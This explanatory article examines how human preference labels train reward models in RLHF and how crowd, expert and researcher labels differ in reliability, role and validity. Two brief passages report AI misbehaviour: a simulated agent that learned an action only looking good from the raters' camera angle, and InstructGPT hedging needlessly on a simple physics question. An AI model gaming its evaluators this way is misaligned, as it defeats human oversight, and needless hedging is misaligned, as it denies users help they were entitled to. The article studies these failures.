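# Which human preference labels are valid training data for RLHF, and how crowd and expert labels differ

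## What a preference label is and how it trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer good. They collect many thousands of these judgments, fit a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well on the second model. A preference label is one such judgment, recorded either as a choice of the better of two answers or as a score from which such a choice follows.

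These labels come from workers on annotation platforms, people with professional degrees, users who click on one of two answers in a chat window, and programmers who keep or delete a suggested line of code. The usual training procedure pools all their labels. Following a single label from the rater's screen into the model makes it easier to discuss whether they should be pooled.

### From the screen to a score

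Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff", and adds that it is basically just physics. The rater picks A.

Raters often do more than pick the better answer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, shows the interface that Anthropic used in its early work. The rater talks with the model, sees two candidate replies, and marks a point on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Before training, the developers reduce that mark to a binary label, with one answer chosen and the other rejected. In Llama 2, Meta tried to keep some of the lost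 information by adding a margin to the training formula that grew with the strength of the preference, but it dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The binary label is also purely relative, so if both answers are wrong, the chosen one is only the less wrong of the two.

To turn such bits into scores, developers assume a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, which may be any number, turns this into

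P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature, and says it worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

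The reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number after reading a prompt and an answer. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all labels:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31; if the rater chose B, it is 1.31. Training pushes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the reward model therefore pushes the scores almost three times as much as one that confirms it, whether the rater clicked carelessly or is a specialist with good reason to disagree.

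In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from the starting model. The algorithm maximizes the average score r(x, y) minus β times the divergence between the new model and the old, where x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. No person needs to judge the answers at this stage, so raters influence the language model only through the reward model's scores.

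Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the chosen and rejected answers without a reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, but replaces r with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a reference model (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*).

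### What the formula leaves out

The score r depends on a prompt and an answer. Neither the formula nor the loss has a term for who judged, what they could see, or how long they took. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects the label but isn't given to the reward model. One of their main examples is the rater's identity, which is hidden because developers combine the data anonymously. The interchangeability assumption is that every preference label is the same kind of data, whoever gave it and in whatever setting. Anyone who trains with this loss makes that assumption, whether or not they believe it.

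A reward model trained on labels from a mixed pool of raters gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, these scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Their example is a chatbot that helps with college applications and learns from its customers, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of customers gain one unit of benefit from an answer that omits the grant and 20% lose ten units, that answer wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although it lowers average benefit by 1.2 units. Likewise, an answer with an error can get the higher score if only one rater in five notices the error.

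The Bradley–Terry model can be extended to account for how reliable each rater is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a rationality factor that multiplies the difference in scores. The factor is larger for more reliable raters, while less reliable raters choose closer to chance. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar factor for a rater's commitment. At 0 the rater labels at random, and at 1 the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which therefore assumes that every rater is fully committed.

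This repair lets raters differ in how noisy their choices are but assumes they all share the same underlying scores, so it does not cover two professionals who value different things in an answer. A developer also cannot count on separating raters by their preferences afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone do not identify the mix of preferences in a varied group of raters; identifying it takes rankings of three or more answers.

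In practice, much of the information is lost before training starts. According to *REALM* (2026), most pipelines for supervised fine-tuning (the earlier stage, in which a model imitates example answers) combine labels by majority vote and discard the annotators' identities. Huang and colleagues object that in preference data, a three-to-two vote usually counts as much as a five-to-zero vote.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) shows how common the assumption is, although its experiment had a different purpose. It used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain and two from crowd workers who needed no background in it. For every comparison in the training set, the researchers drew one of the four labels at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". The reward model was therefore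 equally likely to learn from a graduate's label or a crowd worker's.

The study tested whether the strength of a preference helps a reward model. When agreement among the four labels was the measure of strength, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points over the plain Bradley–Terry model. Using the raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time was not a useful signal, perhaps because the raters also had to answer further questions about each pair. The labels that a random draw discards therefore carry information. This comparison doesn't show whether the graduates' labels were better, because the variants differed in the strength signal and not in whose judgments they used.

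### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is how much repeated judgments agree, whether they come from different raters or from one rater at different times. Validity is whether a judgment measures what the training is meant to improve. RLHF papers tend to report reliability, because anyone with two labels on the same item can compute it.

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the percentage of items on which they agree, but it overstates their agreement because guessing also produces matches. Chance-corrected measures adjust for this. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For example, two raters might agree on 73% of comparisons, which is close to the rates that the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues collects from early RLHF projects. On a balanced choice between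 two answers, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. The survey also reports a project in which researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing among four answers. Chance agreement there is 25%, so kappa is about 0.47, nearly the same as in the first example despite the lower percentage.

Raw agreement is even more misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Two raters who each label 90% of answers harmless at random will agree on about 82% of them, but their kappa will be about zero. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with more than two raters, missing labels and graded scales. For scores on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters or error.

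None of these numbers measures validity. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better and two raters err independently of each other. They agree on about 73% of pairs if each is right 84% of the time, but also if each is wrong 84% of the time, say because both mistake confident prose for correct prose. The kappa is the same in both cases. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not systematic ones, which favor the same kind of answer each time.

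The survey gives a case of the second kind from robotics research. A simulated agent learned a behaviour that looked good only from the human raters' camera angle. Raters who saw only that angle could have agreed perfectly and still been wrong, so adding more of them would not have helped.

This matters for methods that try to make mixed data usable by estimating each rater's reliability. Huang and colleagues' method infers the true preference for each comparison from the votes, estimates how often each rater matches that preference, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It then gives each comparison a consistency score, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and about 0.03 for a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters. A final rescaling narrows this gap considerably, and by the paper's formula even an evenly split comparison keeps half the maximum weight. *RE-PO* (2025) applies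 a related procedure to MultiPref and other data, and reports a large group of raters with high estimated reliability and a persistent tail with low reliability.

A rater can end up in that tail by clicking carelessly or by knowing something the others do not, since both procedures measure people against a consensus or against the preferences the model is already learning. This weighting should help when most raters are competent, but it could suppress correct labels from a small group of experts who keep contradicting a mistake the other raters share.

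*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes testing raters against themselves instead, by checking whether a person's judgments stay the same over time, under different wording and in a different order. Disagreement between people who are each consistent then counts as a real difference in preference, and any other disagreement counts as an artifact of the measurement. This separates the two better, though a person can also be consistently wrong. What counts as wrong depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who apply the designers' judgment, raters who inform the designers about a fact and raters who decide on behalf of a public.

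### Expertise, context and stakes

The usual remedy for doubtful labels is "expert feedback", a phrase that conflates expertise, context and stakes. Expertise is what the rater knows. Context is what the rater can see of the task, such as the whole conversation or only its last turn, the source document or only the summary, or the program that a piece of code has to fit into. Stakes are what the rater loses if the output is bad.

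Expertise, context and a personal stake in the answer don't always go together. A cardiologist who compares two anonymous answers on an annotation platform has expertise but little context and no personal stake. A tenant who asks a chatbot about their own lease has plenty of context and a good deal at stake but may know no law. In MultiPref, the graduates and the crowd workers labeled the same pairs for the same project, so comparing the two groups would mainly test the effect of expertise. It would show little about what either group would have preferred if they had needed the answers for a task of their own.

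The following terms keep the combinations apart.

| Rater | Expertise | Context | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd rater: judges outputs for pay on a platform | No required training in the subject | What the platform shows | No use of their own for the output |
| Domain expert: has professional training in the subject | Professional | Varies, often no more than a crowd rater has | Varies, often none |
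| In-workflow expert: a domain expert judging in the course of their own work | Professional | The actual task | Needs the result |

In-workflow experts look best in every column of the table, but the table omits their goal, which is to finish the job. They may accept a suggestion because it is good or because it is close enough to fix by hand. High stakes make people pay attention to the output, but their clicks are still an imperfect measure of its quality.

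### Where developers still use human labels

In 2026 human preferences are one of several training signals. When software can check an answer, such as a mathematical result or a program that has to pass tests, developers can base the reward on that check and don't need preferences. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes preferences as the signal for the remaining cases, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

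Preference labels and automatic checks overlap. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", a developer can sample one answer with the instruction and one without, then have code label the first as chosen. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer, extend checking to looser tasks, though somebody has to choose the criteria. In AI feedback, a language model picks the better answer instead of a human rater.

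Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it; the largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human labels. Cost is an obvious reason. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

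According to Lambert, the developers of the most popular models still buy labels from professional workforces. Applications also collect choices from users during everyday use. Some companies train on those choices, and others use them only to compare models. Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, sells such comparisons to companies and reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, about eight months after it began selling them.

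Much of the other spending on human data now goes to writing prompts and to tasks at the edge of what models can do. Lambert says developers still need people to write example answers in areas such as healthcare and law. Raters without training in these subjects would also struggle to tell a good answer from one that is only plausible. Lambert lists several open questions, including whether labels collected in a paid workplace reflect the preferences of the people who will use the product, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

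## What the first RLHF projects asked of their labelers

Whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values depends partly on who hires them and for what. OpenAI paid freelancers and platform workers to compare outputs for its work on summaries (2020) and for InstructGPT (March 2022), and Anthropic did the same for the chat assistant it described a month later. All three projects trained a reward model on the comparisons. OpenAI looked for people who would judge as its researchers did, while Anthropic looked for people who wrote well and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

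### Summaries the researchers would choose

In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained language models on human comparisons of summaries. Their labelers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the models learned to copy. The researchers thought the resulting summaries were fairly poor.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that could summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or fragments of words) as well as possible "according to our judgments". They could not compare enough summaries themselves, so they hired labelers to do it.

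The researchers first compared many summaries, discussed disagreements with a few labelers, and wrote instructions for a larger group, whom they recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid by the hour. New labelers worked through a shared training set, and for some pairs they were immediately told which summary the researchers had picked and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay, though the researchers later fired the lowest performers. After training, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a common pool, which let the team compare labelers. The researchers discussed difficult cases in a chat room, in office hours and sometimes in video calls.

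The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no rule for weighing one quality against another. Labelers were to learn this "through practice and feedback on our website", which meant learning it from the researchers' choices. Before comparing two summaries, labelers also wrote down what each one seemed to mean, without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss.

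The team worried that labelers' standards might shift over the months, so most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by Reddit users. Labelers preferred each source at about the same rate throughout. Of the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree.

### InstructGPT and the absent customer

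Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from summaries to almost anything a customer might type, including stories, factual questions and requests for advice. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale, and screened them in four ways:

- Candidates marked which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, violent or political, for example), and researchers compared the marks with their own.
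- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and researchers again compared the rankings with theirs.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The team wanted a range of backgrounds but could not legally hire by demographic group.

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. Once hired, a labeler ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. To save money, the team usually had only one labeler judge each comparison.

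These labelers had to infer what the customer wanted from the prompt alone, and didn't know where the answer would be used. The team stopped asking them whether an output was "potentially harmful" because they had to speculate too much about how someone would use it. It also generally told them to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge. Some labelers used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they didn't speak.

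The instructions also changed between training and the final evaluation. While labeling the training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same labeler, comparing the same two answers, could therefore correctly prefer useful but dangerous advice in one phase and reject it in the other. A dataset that mixed the two phases would contain contradictory labels even if every labeler had followed the instructions.

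Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and they suspect this instruction led the model to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could predict this accurately. Careful labelers are more likely than careless ones to produce this error, and agreement among careful labelers would hide it.

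*Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical reading of InstructGPT, compares onboarding the labelers to training the model, remarking that "human labour also needs reinforcing". The comparison fits because the researchers trained the labelers before using their labels to train the reward model.

### Anthropic's writers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues first used US-based workers with the "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They conjectured that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also be better judges of the replies. They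 vetted a further group from Upwork just as lightly and settled on about 30 regular workers. They banned a few people for very poor data but did not otherwise filter workers by the quality of their labels.

The workers wrote the prompts themselves, so unlike the InstructGPT labelers, they knew what the prompts were meant to ask. In one version of the task, they asked the model for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

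Bai and colleagues say they wanted to test training techniques, not to define the values involved, so they let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They also had practical reasons for not checking labels more strictly. They had tried having workers review one another's conversations, but choosing between replies got harder as conversations became more sophisticated. Workers who often raised difficult subjects therefore tended to get lower agreement scores, and filtering on agreement would have removed some of the most useful workers. The team also tried judging workers by how well they reviewed others, but these results matched poorly with the researchers' own assessment of the workers' conversations.

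### Agreement with whom

The three papers report agreement between different pairs of people.

| Project | Who is compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Labelers with researchers, estimated for the training data | 73% |
| Summaries | Labelers with one another, training data | 72% |
| Summaries | Labelers with researchers, on outputs of one early model | 77% |
| Summaries | Researchers with one another, on outputs of the same model | 73% |
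| InstructGPT | Screened labelers with one another | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened labelers with one another | 77.3% |
| Anthropic | Workers with researchers, about 320 comparisons | 63% |

InstructGPT's 72.6% and Anthropic's 63% don't show that OpenAI's labelers were better, because the OpenAI figure compares labelers with one another, while the Anthropic figure compares them with researchers. In the InstructGPT rows, people who had not gone through the screening agreed with one another more often than those who had. This shows that people can agree with one another at this rate without first being selected for agreeing with OpenAI. It doesn't show that screening did harm, since the unscreened group produced no training data and may have judged different outputs.

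Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models trained on some labelers could predict the choices of others. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the excluded group 69.6% of the time. Labelers on this team, which OpenAI had selected and trained, were therefore close to interchangeable, but the test did not include people outside the team.

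The most detailed agreement figures come from the summarization project. Labelers agreed with researchers from about 65% of the time, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two random samples from the same trained model. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on such pairs, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, which probably raises all these figures.

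These agreement rates show that researchers' judgments are an imperfect check on labelers. If researchers share a standard and err independently, their 73% agreement with each other again means that each meets it on about 84% of pairs. A labeler who always met the standard would therefore agree with any one researcher only 84% of the time. By the same arithmetic, labelers who agree with researchers on 77% of pairs meet the standard on about 90%. This doesn't establish that labelers are better than researchers, because the agreement rates have standard errors of 2 and 4 points and people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs. Still, a disagreement between a labeler and a researcher may be the researcher's mistake, and a cutoff like InstructGPT's 75% would exclude some researchers too if they agreed no better than they did on summaries.

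The researchers may have reached the 95% figure by pointing out details that others had overlooked, which removed errors, or by settling on a convention for cases that had no answer before. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations, though it attributes much of the noise to comparisons being difficult and subjective. Either way, a single researcher's first choice is a weak gold standard. Combining labelers' judgments also helped, since the majority of three labelers matched the researchers more often than one labeler did.

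Anthropic's 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.26 on a balanced choice, compared with 0.46 for 73% agreement. Bai and colleagues call the 63% poor, but they suspect that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. That model, trained on the workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more than the workers did, as one would expect if many of the workers' disagreements with the researchers were random and cancelled out in training. Other disagreements were systematic. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, even though their detailed instructions warned them to be suspicious of any link.

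OpenAI's approach became standard. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, notes that agreement may be low even after researchers have screened labelers for the necessary skills. It then describes screening them further by two standard criteria, agreement with other labelers and with experts. In the OpenAI projects, researchers took the experts' place. They knew what they wanted from the model, but that did not make them experts on the subjects of the prompts.

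### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether 63% is a bad result depends on the workers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, describes three roles a rater may have: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A rater who disagrees with the designers is wrong, and the designers can overrule the label without reconsidering their own view. In the evidence role, a rater's disagreement gives the designers a reason to reconsider a belief. The belief may concern a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find an expression offensive. In the authority role, raters decide on behalf of a public. Their judgment, like a vote, gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers remain unconvinced.

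A single contractor has no such authority. Coyne suggests that raters can gain it if they form a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be guided by them. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

Each role calls for a different way of running the project.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
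| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' labels and other raters | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Against other raters | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement | The share of raters on each side |
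| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps a majority |

The case for reducing labels on a factual question to a single verdict rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters are right more often than not and err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority about 84% of the time. Majority voting offers no such gain when the goal is to learn how a community is divided, because the answer is then the distribution of views.

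Coyne places both OpenAI projects under extension and Anthropic's under evidence. His example of authority is jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 as a method for classifying things like toxic comments. It models each annotator in a dataset separately. The practitioner then chooses which people or groups should decide the outcome, and in what proportion. Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can make every user happy, so somebody has to choose whose view counts. Jury learning is close to authority, but the practitioner still picks the jury. A jury picked to produce a convenient verdict would fail Coyne's own test of being random or representative.

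Coyne calls combining the authority and extension roles in one project flatly inconsistent, because selecting people who agree with the designers, and correcting them when they stray, destroys the independence their authority rests on. He says extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they involve different standards, unless the designers want to track an outside standard, such as the community's view of harm. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdicts people may accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random from the public.

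Coyne also names three ways a project can go wrong by mixing roles. The first is self-defeat, where one part of the design undermines another. He finds minor cases in both companies' work. OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups they understood, which suits the evidence role better than the extension role, and Anthropic discussed hard cases on Slack with its supposedly independent workers. The second is fragmentation, where vague instructions leave each rater to guess the role. If labelers are told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply company policy, another their own values and a third what they think the public believes. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement between raters in much of the field. The third is misattribution, where a company claims to defer to experts or the public while keeping control. The company can then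 appear to have passed on responsibility for harmful outputs when it is still responsible for them.

### One joke under each role

Suppose a user asks for a joke for a wedding speech. Answer A is about people from the groom's home region being stupid, and answer B makes fun of his cooking. A rater from that region finds A insulting and picks B. The developer's policy permits jokes about regions if they contain no slurs, and the researchers think A is funnier.

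If the rater's job is to apply the researchers' labeling policy to more examples, her label is invalid, wherever she comes from. The researchers can correct it, explain the policy to her, and stop sending her work if she keeps choosing this way.

Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so on his account the developer should collect evidence about what people think. If the raters form a representative sample, the label is valid even when most of the others choose A. Deleting it would be like deleting an unpopular answer from a poll. But if the developer had asked her whether most people would take offence, and she had said yes because she was offended herself, her answer could be wrong.

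The disagreement may also be about a fact. If A depends on a word that outsiders do not recognize as a slur, she may be right and everyone else wrong, and the developer would need more raters from the region to find out. Even a developer who wants only extension should care, because its own policy forbids slurs.

A labeler's preference label is a vote if she belongs to a randomly chosen panel whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow. Others can outvote her, but nobody can correct her label. The same label is not a vote if the developer hired her on Upwork, however strongly she feels about it.

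The role also changes what the reward model should learn. Suppose ten raters see the pair and seven pick A. For extension, or for a panel that decides by majority, the developer records a win for A. Training on that single label keeps pushing the two scores apart, because the loss always falls as the gap grows. For a poll, the developer keeps all ten labels, and the Bradley–Terry model fits them best when A's score is about 0.85 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3. Coyne adds that evidence and authority may both justify giving some groups extra weight; the people the joke is about would be obvious candidates.

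### Reading a role from a paper

Coyne classifies projects mainly by how their authors describe and justify them, and looks at a project's design when the description is unclear. His classification can therefore depend on which sentence he quotes.

For InstructGPT he quotes a passage in which the researchers write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences. The paper lists this as the second of four influences on the data. The others are the labelers' preferences, what customers asked for, and how OpenAI selected those customers, initially from a waitlist seeded with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. OpenAI gave a similar account when it announced the model, adding the preferences implicit in its usage policies.

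InstructGPT still supports Coyne's label, because the researchers screened labelers for agreement, wrote the guidelines and settled edge cases. But they also asked labelers to work out what a customer meant, which is a question of fact on which a researcher has no special insight. InstructGPT therefore fits Coyne's exception better than plain extension, because the researchers wanted the model to serve someone else's intention. By Coyne's reasoning, they should then have chosen labelers who were good at recognizing that intention. Agreement with researchers could not test this skill, since the researchers were also guessing what the customer meant.

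The term "evidence" fits Anthropic's project only loosely. Bai and colleagues did hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. But they dropped peer review because it worked badly in open-ended conversations, and they hoped to find better methods later, so we can infer little from the lack of strict checks about the role they had in mind. Their appendix contains detailed instructions, with sample replies marked as great or terrible and rules to reward politeness and never to reward a false claim, and they gave their regular workers guidance on Slack every day. They also called 63% agreement with researchers poor, so they were treating the researchers' view as the standard.

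Coyne also places a DeepMind project under evidence, which raises a similar doubt. The project's raters looked for violations of rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Asking whether an answer breaks a developer's rule is close to asking which answer best fits company policy, and Coyne gives that second question as an example of extension.

How a team handles disagreements between labelers and researchers is a better guide than the wording. In the summarization project, the researchers usually explained their choice and expected the labeler to adjust, which treats the labeler as an extension of the researcher. Yet when they tested their models on news articles, labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary that came with it. The researchers treated this preference as evidence, checked by hand, and generally agreed with the labelers. Anthropic's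 researchers did neither, but measured the disagreement afterwards and trained on the labels anyway.

One label can serve two roles, at least when the same raters suit both. A careful reader who spots an invented detail in a summary provides evidence about a fact and also does what the researchers would have wanted had they noticed the detail. But when a representative panel and the company disagree about tone, one label cannot serve both roles, because either the panel's choice stands or the company can overrule it.

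### Splitting the question

Coyne recommends that developers stop asking for one overall preference and instead divide annotation into separate dimensions, choosing the raters, instructions and checks for each. In his scheme, developers can decide questions of tone themselves, through extension. They need evidence about community standards to judge offensiveness, and evidence from people who know the subject to judge medical dosage. Deciding whether a model should take a stance on a politically contested question requires authority. He considers "helpfulness" too broad to be one dimension because it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

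InstructGPT's labelers marked whether each answer made things up, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group, among other questions, but the reward model was trained only on their overall rankings. Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately, and reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. The two sets of labels came from only partly overlapping workers and conversations, so the question asked was not the only difference between them. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating all preference labels as the same kind of data. A reward model trained on both kinds together could handle both, and larger models did this better than small ones.

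Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. A language model gave that feedback by applying principles that people had written. Coyne reads this as a mixture, in which the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles and the model supplies evidence about what the words in them mean.

Labeling each dimension separately is more expensive because each needs its own raters and possibly its own reward model, and at some point another pipeline will not be worth the money. The dimensions must also be combined when the language model learns to prefer a single answer, so somebody must decide how much an accurate dose counts against an offensive phrase. Coyne does not specify these weights, but points out that a single overall label already contains them. OpenAI set the weights for InstructGPT and reversed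 them between training and the final evaluation.

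## The same rater asked twice: PRISM and PluriHarms

Developers assume that a rater who picks an answer has a preference to report, whatever the rater's role and whoever sets the weights. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that developers should ask whether labels record preferences at all before asking how to combine them. As evidence, they use two public datasets in which the same person judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once.

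Their doubts come from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers barely correlated on several issues. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People may care about a question without having a ready answer, so they construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. The form of the question can then change their answer. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. RLHF projects face the same problem because some collect choices and others collect scores.

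### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories, each with its own sign and treatment.

| Category | What the rater is doing | Sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without any preference because the task requires an answer | Very different scores for the same item, where the content gives no reason for a preference | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
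| Constructed preference | Working out a preference on the spot | Scores that change with wording or context, where several standards are reasonable | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the item or misunderstanding the task | Scores that make no sense, such as a high mark for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Stable over time and across wordings, and in line with related views | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

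A single label can't show which category it belongs to, because a rater with no preference between A and B still has to click on one, and that click looks like any other. Researchers can address this by asking the same rater again, either repeating the identical item later (a test–retest check) or asking the question in different words (a framing check).

### Finding the repeats

Few preference datasets contain repeat ratings from the same rater. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. The participants wrote their own prompts and rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider produced a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. They first rated answers from up to four models. In later turns, they rated two answers at a time from the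 model they had scored highest.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each score the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). The scores are not preference labels in the usual sense, because people judged prompts rather than answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores were 15 or more points apart. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

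Neither percentage measures how often people contradicted themselves. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the answers were not identical, so the rater may have liked one better. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected the prompts in four of those pairs to differ in harm. By the counts in their appendix, the rater scored the more harmful prompt higher, as expected, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations. Unexpected gaps of more than 15 points make up about 17% of the 673 observations.

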